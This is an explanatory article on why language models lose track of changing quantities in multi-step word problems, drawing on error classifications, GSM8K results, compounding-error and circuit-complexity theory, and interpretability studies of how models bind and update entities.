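# How language models lose track of quantities in multi-step word problems, and why the errors are hard to notice

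## What a multi-step word problem demands, and how a solution goes wrong

A multi-step word problem is an arithmetic question told as a short story. Quantities grow, shrink or change hands, and the last sentence asks for one of them. Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on these problems because solving them takes both reading and calculation, and because the answer is a single number that can be marked right or wrong.

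The strongest models now solve nearly all school-level problems. Smaller and cheaper models fail more often, and some of their failures are hard to notice. A model may carry an outdated or misplaced quantity into a later step, calculate correctly with it, and reach a wrong answer in fluent prose.

### Writing a solution one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduces this process to two repeated steps. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities. The software adds it to the text, and the model uses the longer text as input for the next token. After the words "Leo gives her half of his stickers, which is", a model might put most of the probability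 on "7", some on "3" and a little on many other tokens.

Because a model samples each token partly by chance, it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. It also can't erase tokens it has already written. It can correct a wrong number later, but that number stays in the text the model uses to generate every later token.

A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Users can get one from an ordinary model by asking it to think step by step, which *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) calls chain-of-thought prompting. The study left out this request for "reasoning" models, whose training makes them work this way. A chain of thought works like scratch paper, where each written result is available to every later step, but the benefit varies. *EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis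 and Frey, 2025) tested 23 small models and found only modest gains from it.

### The state of a story

Maya has 24 stickers. She gives a third of them to Leo, then buys 10 more. Leo, who started with 6, gives Maya half of what he now has. How many stickers does Maya have at the end?

The state of the story at a given point is the value of every quantity and who or what each value belongs to. Here the state is two numbers, and each event changes at least one of them.

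| Event | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 6 |
| Maya gives Leo a third of hers, 24 ÷ 3 = 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Maya buys 10 | 26 | 14 |
| Leo gives Maya half of his, 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | 33 | 7 |

Maya has 33. The total confirms it: the two began with 30 stickers between them, Maya bought 10, and 33 + 7 = 40.

The awkward quantity is Leo's 14. It appears nowhere in the problem, so the solver has to work it out, and the only number that the text attaches to Leo is 6. That 6 also comes late. By the time the reader learns of it, Maya's gift has already made it out of date. Now take a solution of the kind a model might write:

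> A third of 24 is 24 ÷ 3 = 8, so Maya has 24 − 8 = 16 stickers left. She buys 10 more, which makes 16 + 10 = 26. Leo had 6 stickers and gives Maya half, which is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Maya therefore has 26 + 3 = 29 stickers.

All five equations are true, and Maya's count is correct until the last line. The only error is using 6 where the story requires 14. The first step subtracted 8 stickers from Maya's count, but no step added them to Leo's. A reader could catch the error by adding the final counts, since Maya's 29 and Leo's remaining 3 make 32 instead of 40. But to do that, the reader has to work out Leo's count, which the solution leaves out.

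### State-tracking errors, slips and misreadings

A state-tracking error is a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if its arithmetic is right. The answer 29 comes from using an outdated value. A solver might instead swap the owners and halve Maya's 26, getting 26 + 13 = 39. Skipping an update, such as the purchase of 10, gives 16 + 7 = 23. A solver can also follow every change correctly but report the wrong quantity, such as the 7 stickers that Leo has left.

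In an arithmetic slip, the solution uses the right quantities and operation but gets the wrong result, as in 26 + 7 = 34. Anyone who redoes the sum will find the error.

A model can also go wrong earlier, by misreading a sentence. Suppose it takes "gives a third to Leo" to mean that Maya keeps a third. She then keeps 8 and gives away 16, so Leo has 22. Her purchase brings her to 18, half of Leo's 22 is 11, and the answer is 18 + 11 = 29. The model has kept every quantity up to date and done the arithmetic correctly, but for a different story. Using the outdated 6 also gives 29, so the answer alone cannot identify the error. Sometimes the working cannot either. A model that writes 6 ÷ 2 = 3 may have failed to add the gift of 8, or it may have read "who had 6" as Leo's count after the gift.

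The kind of error also affects how easily a checker finds it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models asked to point to the faulty step in a student's solution placed errors from misunderstanding the question much later than they occurred. They did not show this lag with calculation errors.

### How published classifications draw the lines

Researchers who sort wrong solutions into types agree on the clear cases but disagree on the rest. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines nine types and ties most of them to a place in the equation. A calculation error appears to the right of the equals sign. If one number on the left is wrong, the error can be a "context value error" (a wrong number from the question) or a "contradictory step" (a wrong reference to an earlier result). Counting and unit-conversion errors also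 belong on the left, and a plus in place of a minus is an operator error.

This comes close to the division between slips and state-tracking errors, but the use of Leo's old 6 doesn't clearly belong to any one type. If the solution had first written that Leo has 14 and then halved 6, the step would be contradictory. The solution never works out the 14, so it also fits "missing step", the type for solutions that leave out a necessary inference. "Context value error" fits badly, because the question does give 6 as Leo's number. The models in the study also had trouble telling the types apart. When Li and colleagues asked them to name an error's type, the models often labelled other types as calculation errors, and missing steps were the hardest for them to recognise.

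Mechanical rules remove some of this doubt but have drawbacks. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) dropped the story and gave models explicit procedures, with lines such as "S5 = S4 − S2", so that a program could check each intermediate value. The program recalculates each step from the values the model itself wrote earlier, so a step does not count as wrong merely because it inherits a bad number. For the first step that fails, the program looks for a skipped step, a trace that breaks off, operands in the wrong order, a wrong operation, or a wrong operand. It identifies a wrong operand when the written result fits some other available values. It labels any other failure an arithmetic error.

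So "arithmetic error" is a catch-all category. It can include steps that use the wrong quantity and then miscalculate, as well as steps that round coarsely. For one model, Magistral Small, the average share of steps before the first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1% when the researchers loosened the tolerance from 0.1% to 1%.

Other schemes divide these errors differently. *MathEDU* (2025), which deals with students' work, classes an incorrect number substitution as a "careless error" but the wrong selection of information from the problem as a "wrong mathematical operation/concept". Halving Leo's 6 could fit either category. *MathAgent* (2025) has a separate class for misinterpreting the question, and its example is a solver who gives a number when the question asks for a letter. Answering with Leo's stickers instead of Maya's is a fairly similar mistake. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains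 Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a class for steps that build on earlier mistakes, and its examples include the use of wrong intermediate results. Read literally, that class includes both steps that correctly use an incorrect number from earlier and steps that introduce a new error by picking the wrong number.

*Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two strong models could sort wrong solutions into the nine error types of Li and colleagues. GPT-4o chose the right type 35.65% of the time and Claude 3.5 27.45%, and both often changed their label when they saw the same case again. Sun and colleagues blame vague and overly broad definitions. In their alternative, GPT-4o describes each error in its own words and an algorithm groups similar descriptions. This produced 39 groups and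 raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 83.33%.

The error groups come from 304,865 wrong solutions by 15 models. The share of errors from misunderstanding the problem's requirements fell from 13.56% in the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) to 8.58% in the largest (405 billion). "Inconsistent variable substitutions", probably the group closest to state-tracking errors, almost vanished in larger models. This suggests that wrong quantities are a weakness of small models in particular, although another language model assigned the labels and the data mix school problems with competition mathematics. Because papers define error types differently, their percentages of "calculation errors" are not comparable.

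### GSM8K and current scores

Much of the evidence on word problems comes from GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a set of about 8,500 school problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. Its test portion has 1,319 problems, each taking two to eight steps. *EffGen* (2026) reproduces a typical one, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. The solution is 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. No value goes out of date along the way, so a GSM8K problem can have several steps and still require almost no tracking of state. The sticker problem, with six calculations, is within the same range of length but requires much more tracking.

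Scoring depends only on the final answer, not on the working. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives each model one attempt per question, uses a text-matching rule to extract the last number, and counts the answer as correct if that number exactly equals the reference. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses both a strict and a flexible rule to extract the number.

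Scores depend heavily on a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers have no common threshold for "small". Panda and colleagues use the word for models of up to 4 billion parameters and call 7 billion mid-scale, and Karki and colleagues stopped at 4 billion. A broader definition, which includes the popular 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, sets the limit at about 10 billion. Companies do not disclose the size of their cheapest commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku, so it is safer to call those "fast-tier" than "small".

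The strongest models have little room left to improve on GSM8K. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026), GPT-5 solved 97.4% of 400 GSM8K problems, averaged over three runs, and the much older GPT-4 solved 94.9%. In results from Rinberg and colleagues for the Claude 4.5 family, the fast-tier Haiku solved about 89% and the largest model, Opus, solved about 97%. Haiku missed 145 of the 1,319 test problems, and Opus solved 110 of those 145.

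Recent figures for small open models are harder to find. Karki and colleagues write that such models often score near zero on GSM8K when the prompt contains no worked examples, but they give no numbers, and their own results suggest that this is truer of older models than newer ones. On EasyMath, their set of everyday questions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from 2021 scored 13.85%, while Qwen2.5 scored 88.31% with 0.5 billion parameters and 93.08% with 1.5 billion. Some EasyMath questions also require state tracking. In one, a $40 shirt gets a 20% discount and then a further 10%, and the second discount applies to $32. But most of the set is simpler than GSM8K, so these scores cannot substitute for the missing GSM8K scores.

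Language models still make real errors on GSM8K, although a score of 97% makes the benchmark look solved and some developers no longer report it for new models. Vendrow and colleagues checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed questions. They ran several frontier models on 300 GSM8K questions and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They removed 26 badly written questions, including one about a farmer whose ten stalls become twenty halfway through, and corrected the reference answer to another. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures were real. Each of the 24 models missed at least one of the 274 questions that remained. DeepSeek-R1 missed one, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed ten and Mistral Small missed nineteen.

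Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, and later ones have probably closed part of the gap. But the same reasoning applies to the Claude 4.5 figures. Flawed questions may account for many of the 35 problems that all three models missed, but they are a poor explanation for the 110 that Haiku missed and Opus solved, since Opus reached the reference answer.

A model's average score also hides the kinds of problem on which it is far less reliable. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number, and rounded it up anyway. In one case it found that 4,422 pupils at 6 to a bus need exactly 737 buses, but answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, the model made this mistake 20% of the time.

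Models may also score higher because they have seen the test problems before. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K, a sign of partial memorisation, but frontier models barely declined. Reworded versions of GSM8K problems also test for memorisation.

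Even without these distortions, a score would be an incomplete guide to how reliable a model is in practice. If failures were independent, a model that solves 97.4% of problems would get ten in a row right about 77% of the time, and one that solves 89% would do so only 31% of the time. The score also doesn't show how confident the model was in its wrong answers, and it counts a wrong answer of 34, which a reader can catch by redoing one sum, the same as a wrong answer of 29 whose sums are all correct.

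## Theory: why keeping track of changing quantities is hard

There are two theoretical reasons to expect a model to lose track of quantities if a story goes on for long enough. First, a small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over many steps. Second, a model does a fixed amount of processing before each token, and some sequences of changes seem to need more. Researchers developed both arguments for much longer tasks than school problems, and they apply only partly to short ones.

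### Compounding errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. It then gets all n steps right with probability p^n. If p is 0.99, the chance of a fully correct solution is about 90% at 10 steps and 38% at 95.

Critics have used this formula to argue that long outputs are bound to fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, credits it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the formula also means a small increase in p can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. The number of steps at which the chance of success drops to s is ln(s)/ln(p). A model with p = 0.99 has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 about 693.

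With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, success rates on GSM8K would range from 98% on its shortest problems to 92% on its longest. Compounding has a larger effect on comparisons between models. If every GSM8K problem took four steps, the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 (89%) and Opus 4.5 (97%) would correspond to per-step accuracies of 97.1% and 99.2%. On a 30-step problem, those per-step accuracies would give success rates of 42% and 80%.

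That extrapolation depends on the assumptions that p stays constant, steps fail independently, and the model never recovers from an error.

The formula p^n doesn't require the steps to be independent. The chance that all n steps are right is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all earlier steps were, so it equals p^n whenever that chance is p at every step. Sinha and colleagues found that an error makes later errors more likely, but this only affects solutions that already contain a mistake. It makes recovery less likely without changing the chance of a flawless solution.

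A constant p is harder to defend. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, reports that errors cluster on a few hard steps. When they do, the number of hard steps can matter much more than the total number of steps. In the sticker problem, the hard step is probably the one that needs Leo's unstated 14. If a model gets that step right 80% of the time and each of the other five 99.9% of the time, it solves the problem 80% of the time. Adding six more easy steps lowers its success rate only to 79%, whereas a constant p fitted to the original problem would predict 63%.

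Recovery also breaks the formula, because a model can notice a wrong number and correct it, or a program can check each step and ask for another attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out what checking can achieve. In their scheme, the system keeps the first result that passes a check and gives up on the task after R rejected attempts at the same step. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that a result which passes is wrong. The chance of getting all N steps right is then at least

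[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

In a made-up example, a system rejects half of all attempts, allows 12 attempts per step and accepts a wrong result 0.02% of the time. Its probability of completing 100 steps correctly is at least 95.6%. Extra attempts make the system less likely to give up, but they don't reduce α, the rate at which it accepts wrong results. This is a problem for state-tracking errors because a check that only redoes the arithmetic will accept 6 ÷ 2 = 3 every time, even when Leo has 14 stickers rather than 6.

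### Do errors really follow p^n?

The best evidence for independent errors comes from long addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and model configurations on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and writing only the answer. All of them made mistakes, though one that could run code made far fewer. Most mistakes by the models without code were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. In a "close carry" error, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. For 44 + 35, a wrong carry gives 89 instead of 79. Together the two kinds accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

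To test whether models err independently on each close carry, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They chose each model's error probability per close carry to match its overall error rate, so they tested independence by looking at where the first error fell. If errors are independent, the number of correct close carries before the first error should follow a geometric distribution. It often did, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

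Misalignment errors differ in that a single shift can make the whole answer wrong, and their rate depends on how the software splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. The evidence for independence therefore covers only one class of arithmetic error, and nobody has shown that state-tracking errors are independent.

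Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave five leading models repetitive tasks of growing length, including addition, and compared the accuracy curves with p^n. The formula did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% at first, then dropped sharply at a length between 7 and 344, depending on the model and task.

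The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries at 15, so their test could not show whether the error rate rises with length. Hou and colleagues varied the length and take the cliff as evidence that errors influence one another. But independent errors within each answer would produce the same curve if the error rate were higher in longer tasks. The cliff shows only that p is not the same for all lengths.

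Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits poorly. They suggest that small imprecisions build up across the text and cause a wrong token only once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q of directions in which the model might plausibly err. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)),

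where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A p^n curve through the same middle point would give about 80% and 40% at the other two lengths. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks they tried, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure. One of the tasks it fitted well resembles a word problem without the story: the model repeatedly multiplies a running value by one given number and adds another.

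All of the curves start near 100%, so it hardly matters which one is right for problems as short as those in GSM8K. The difference is important for predicting performance on long problems from scores on short ones. If accuracy stays level and then drops sharply, a nearly perfect GSM8K score is little help in predicting the problem length at which the drop begins.

### The limits of a single pass

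The computational argument starts from the fact that nearly all language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model updates its representation of every token using information from the tokens before it. It runs through the stack once to produce each new token. A longer problem adds more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that with L layers, information travels at most L steps in a single pass.

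Whether this is enough depends on the kind of change the model has to follow. The order of 1,000 deposits and withdrawals doesn't affect the final balance, and a network that can count many things at once can add them all up in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list. Order does matter when a coin is hidden under one of five cups and the cups are swapped 1,000 times. Merging neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Nobody knows a method of reasonable size that tracks the coin in a fixed number of rounds, regardless of the number of swaps.

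TC0 is the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length, and whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC1 is the class solvable by circuits of simpler gates whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the merging of swaps. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, transformers that answer without written steps stay within TC0, assuming, as is common, that the precision of their numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) therefore proves that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track such rearrangements at every length, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same.

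Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but no one has proved it. *Applicative theories can count*, a logic paper from November 2026, still lists the separation as an open problem. So the limit on transformers is also well supported but unproven.

Such rearrangements have a counterpart in ordinary language. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) gives the phrase "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation moves the reader from one person to another. School arithmetic is on the easier side. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that multiplication, division and sorting of whole numbers all lie within TC0.

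Writing steps down lifts the limit because the model runs another pass for every new token, and each pass can use what the model has already written. A model that writes the position of the coin after each swap has to handle only one swap at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton (a machine that reads its input in order and remembers one of a fixed number of states) with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) goes further and shows that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

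He and colleagues tested this on small transformers that they trained to follow rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. Without written steps, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 updates. Four-layer models that wrote the result after every update solved every length up to the maximum of 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing.

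### Four kinds of update

Word problems rarely involve anything like 128 swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a benchmark that classifies updates more finely, into four levels of difficulty. A constant gets a value once and keeps it. A reassignment by value replaces the old value with a new one that the text states. A self-increment changes a value by a stated amount, so the result depends on the old value. A swap exchanges the values of two variables without stating either new value.

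The benchmark uses generated sequences of swaps and reassignments. The three easier versions are derived from these sequences and keep the same number of variables and the same update positions. The sequences have 2 to 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 updates. Each comes in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions and a story in which Alice "moves to Carol's current location".

| Update | In a sticker story | Possible in one pass, in theory? | Models with 7 billion parameters | Frontier models |
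|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Maya has 24 | Yes | Good | Strong |
| Reassignment by value | Maya now has 16 | Some cases; all in an idealised transformer | About 90% at best | Strong |
| Self-increment | Maya buys 10 more | In an idealised transformer; unsettled for the standard kind | Not reliable | Chance level on long inputs |
| Swap | Maya and Leo trade albums | No, unless TC0 = NC1 | Chance level at every length | Chance level on long inputs |

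The 7-billion-parameter models were Olmo 3 and a hybrid version that combines a transformer with a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token. They had to pick the correct final state from five options, and their scores are for whichever format gave the best results. The frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write the final state themselves. On self-increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. The paper calls them reasoning models. If they wrote out steps before answering, the single-pass limit cannot explain these failures.

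The researchers also trained models of 275 million parameters directly on the benchmark, with sequences of up to 256 updates. Transformers learned constants and reassignments at those lengths but were unreliable on much longer sequences, and they never fully learned swaps. Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, mastered the three easier levels at every length and learned swaps at the lengths it had trained on. Both had the same training data, so the design of the network matters.

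Self-increments are much harder than reassignments, intuitively because they carry earlier mistakes forward. If the text states that Maya now has 16 stickers, any mistake the model made in her earlier count no longer matters. If she buys 10 more, the mistake remains in the new total. The benchmark measures this as sensitivity, the share of steps at which a changed value could alter the final result. Median sensitivity was 0.08 for constants and reassignments, 0.76 for self-increments and 0.75 for swaps. This connects the two theoretical arguments, since the p^n formula assumes no recovery from mistakes, while reassignments provide a kind of automatic recovery that self-increments lack.

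The sticker problem is mostly at the level of self-increments. The opening counts of 24 and 6 are initial values, and the purchase of 10 is a self-increment. The two gifts are harder to classify because each moves a share of what the giver has at that moment, so Leo's new count depends on Maya's current one. This is more complex than adding a stated amount but less complex than a swap, since no one's whole collection changes hands. The story would reach the top level only if it included a sentence such as "Maya and Leo trade albums."

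### What theory leaves open about short problems

These limits don't make the sticker problem hard in theory, because they apply to sequences that grow without bound and the story has only three events. The two-layer networks of He and colleagues could follow about eight updates of the hardest kind without writing anything down. Even small language models typically have two dozen layers or more, and they usually write out their steps. The solution that halves Leo's old 6 leaves out the 14, but a model can easily add 8 to 6 in a single pass.

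The proofs show what some transformer could do with the right parameters, but training may never find those parameters. Networks that He and colleagues trained without written steps reached only 25% accuracy on sequences of 128 operations, drawn from a set of 60 that a single pass can handle in theory. The team also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters such tasks in words, describing an object that turns between 60 orientations. Without written steps, every model scored 3% or less, even when the operations amounted to addition that wraps around at 60. With written steps, the largest model got 62% right after four rotations of the hardest kind. The models did far worse than theory allows on sequences no longer than a school problem. Addition shows the same gap, since a transformer can in principle add numbers exactly but the models that Bie and colleagues tested did not. Kolaitis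 and Sengupta call linking the formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

Theory also doesn't predict which wrong number a model will use. The p^n formula treats all errors alike, and the circuit results only show what is possible and what is not. Neither explains why a model that needs Leo's current count would use the outdated 6 rather than Maya's 26 or a number that appears nowhere in the story.

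## Studies of the model's internals: how quantities are stored, updated and confused

Theory does not predict which wrong number a model will use. Researchers have looked for clues in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Most study texts simpler than word problems, such as stories about boxes whose contents change, so that they can specify the correct state at every point. In the models they examined, a change in the story mostly did not overwrite the earlier fact, which suggests one way an outdated value can end up in a later step.

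### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents Leo's current count, they could record its activations on thousands of similar stories, label each one with the correct count, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information about the count, but the model may not use this information to choose its next word.

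A probe can fail even when the information is present, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't detect. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried to predict the first digit of Gemma 2 2B's answer to an addition problem from the model's activations. A linear probe, which predicts the digit from a weighted sum of the activations, failed at every layer. But a probe based on the assumption that the ten digits lie around a circle was right about 92% of the time in the last few layers.

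Researchers use interventions to test whether the model uses the information. They run the model on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it changes as predicted, those activations affect the answer. If nothing changes, other parts of the model may carry the same information. If the output turns to nonsense, the copied activations may not fit with the rest of the run.

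### How a model retrieves who has what

Researchers call the link between a thing and its attribute a binding. In "Tim loves tea", Tim is bound to tea. To answer "What does Tim love?", a model has to find the right pair among all those in the text. It does this with attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.

The process has roughly three steps. As the model reads "Tim loves tea", attention gathers information about both "Tim" and "tea" into the activations of "tea", the last word of the pair. When asked what Tim loves, the model builds up a pointer to that pair in the activations of the final token. In later layers, attention uses that pointer to retrieve "tea".

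Earlier studies, many of them using only two or three pairs, concluded that the pointer is a position in the list, such as "the fourth pair". In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this on longer lists by copying activations between two runs of the model. In the first run, the text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the second, it pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second run into the first, just before retrieval. The model's new answer shows what the pointer contained.

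| Mechanism | What the copied pointer contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann in it | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

All three mechanisms contributed. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Its signal there was spread over several neighbouring groups, so many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one it indicated. The signal spreads further as the number of groups grows, possibly because the first and last places stand out while middle ones, such as the eleventh and twelfth, are hard to tell apart. The experiments don't establish the cause.

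The other two mechanisms give sharper signals, and word order affects which one the model relies on. In "Tim loves tea", the activations of "tea" can include information about Tim, because the model can attend to earlier words. The model can therefore use Tim's name to find "tea" when asked what he loves. "Who loves tea?" is harder, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and its activations can't include information about a later word. The model then relies more on the reflexive mechanism, a direct pointer to the word "Tim".

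Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how likely the model is to give each possible answer after a swap. For Gemma 2 2B, the predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's real probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of them on all ten.

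The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups. The formula still worked well when the text was ten times as long, but the lexical mechanism weakened as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

These results make it plausible that a model will confuse neighbouring characters in a long story with a large cast. They are less relevant to the sticker problem, because position works well when there are only two owners. The swaps also make the three pointers lead to different pairs. In ordinary text they all lead to the same pair, so an imprecise position need not cause an error if another pointer is precise. The lists stay fixed, so these results don't show how a model handles quantities that change.

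### What happens when the story changes a binding

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B using stories in which the situation changes. Each story lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions to put a new object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the" without writing out any steps first.

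A model could keep a running record of every box, like the table of Maya's and Leo's stickers, or it could retrieve only the relevant information once it reaches the question. To find out which, the team trained two sets of probes on the activations of the last token before the answer. Global probes predicted which box each object was in, and local probes predicted whether each object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes for CodeLlama 13B were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

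So at that point the activations encode the contents of the box in question but not those of the others, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. The model also didn't seem to replay the events in order, since the box's earlier and final contents appeared in about the same layers. Replaying the events should have made the earlier contents easiest to read in earlier layers and the final contents easiest to read in later ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once they reach the question.

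This may not hold for every kind of change. Other researchers had trained small models to follow rearrangements and found that these models do combine the changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the wording explains the difference, since their own instructions name each object that moves, and the model can look the name up.

The model handles an object added to a box much like one stated to be there at the start. It handles removal differently and less reliably. Probes found a "remove tag" in the activations of both the object and the box number in the removal instruction. Erasing the tag at the object made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number made no difference. The model therefore used only the tag on the object. Because that tag doesn't specify a box, it makes the object a less likely answer for every box.

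This does no harm in the original stories, because each object exists only once. The team predicted that the models would fail if an object's name was mentioned in connection with two boxes. They wrote 300 test stories for each of three such cases.

| Test | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama 13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it; the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
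| Two boxes each contain a pill, and an instruction removes one of the pills | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes a peach and a later one puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best single layer restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two tests. In the third, it worked for only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. Correctly predicting new failures is stronger evidence than the probes alone. The pill test is the closest to a word problem, in which several people usually own the same kind of thing. But the study contains no quantities. Its pills are removed entirely, while Maya's gift only reduces her number of stickers.

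### A circuit for swaps

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced one kind of change, a swap, in more detail. In their stories, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, the model must say what is in Box R. They studied two Gemma and two Llama models, ranging from 3 to 12 billion parameters.

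Interventions showed that information about the sock went directly from the sentence that first mentioned it to the answer, while information about the boxes went through the swap instruction and the question. If the model had updated the whole scene straight after the swap, later retrieval should have relied on a new link between Box R and the sock. Copying activations at the colon just before the answer had a much stronger effect on the answer than copying them at the end of the swap sentence, where the effect was limited.

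The model therefore keeps the original pairs and changes which one it looks up when the question comes. Some attention heads, the units that make up attention in each layer, carry information about the two boxes from the swap instruction to the question. Other heads use this information to replace the pointer to R's original contents with a pointer to S's. Heads at the final token then follow the new pointer to the word "sock" in the sentence where it first appeared.

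A model needs only a small share of its heads to choose the right object most of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers kept 38 of 672 heads and replaced the output of the others with averages. The reduced model chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% when they kept 38 randomly chosen heads instead. Reduced versions of other models scored 91% for Gemma 3 12B, 84% for Llama 3.1 8B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B, whose full version also scored only 71%.

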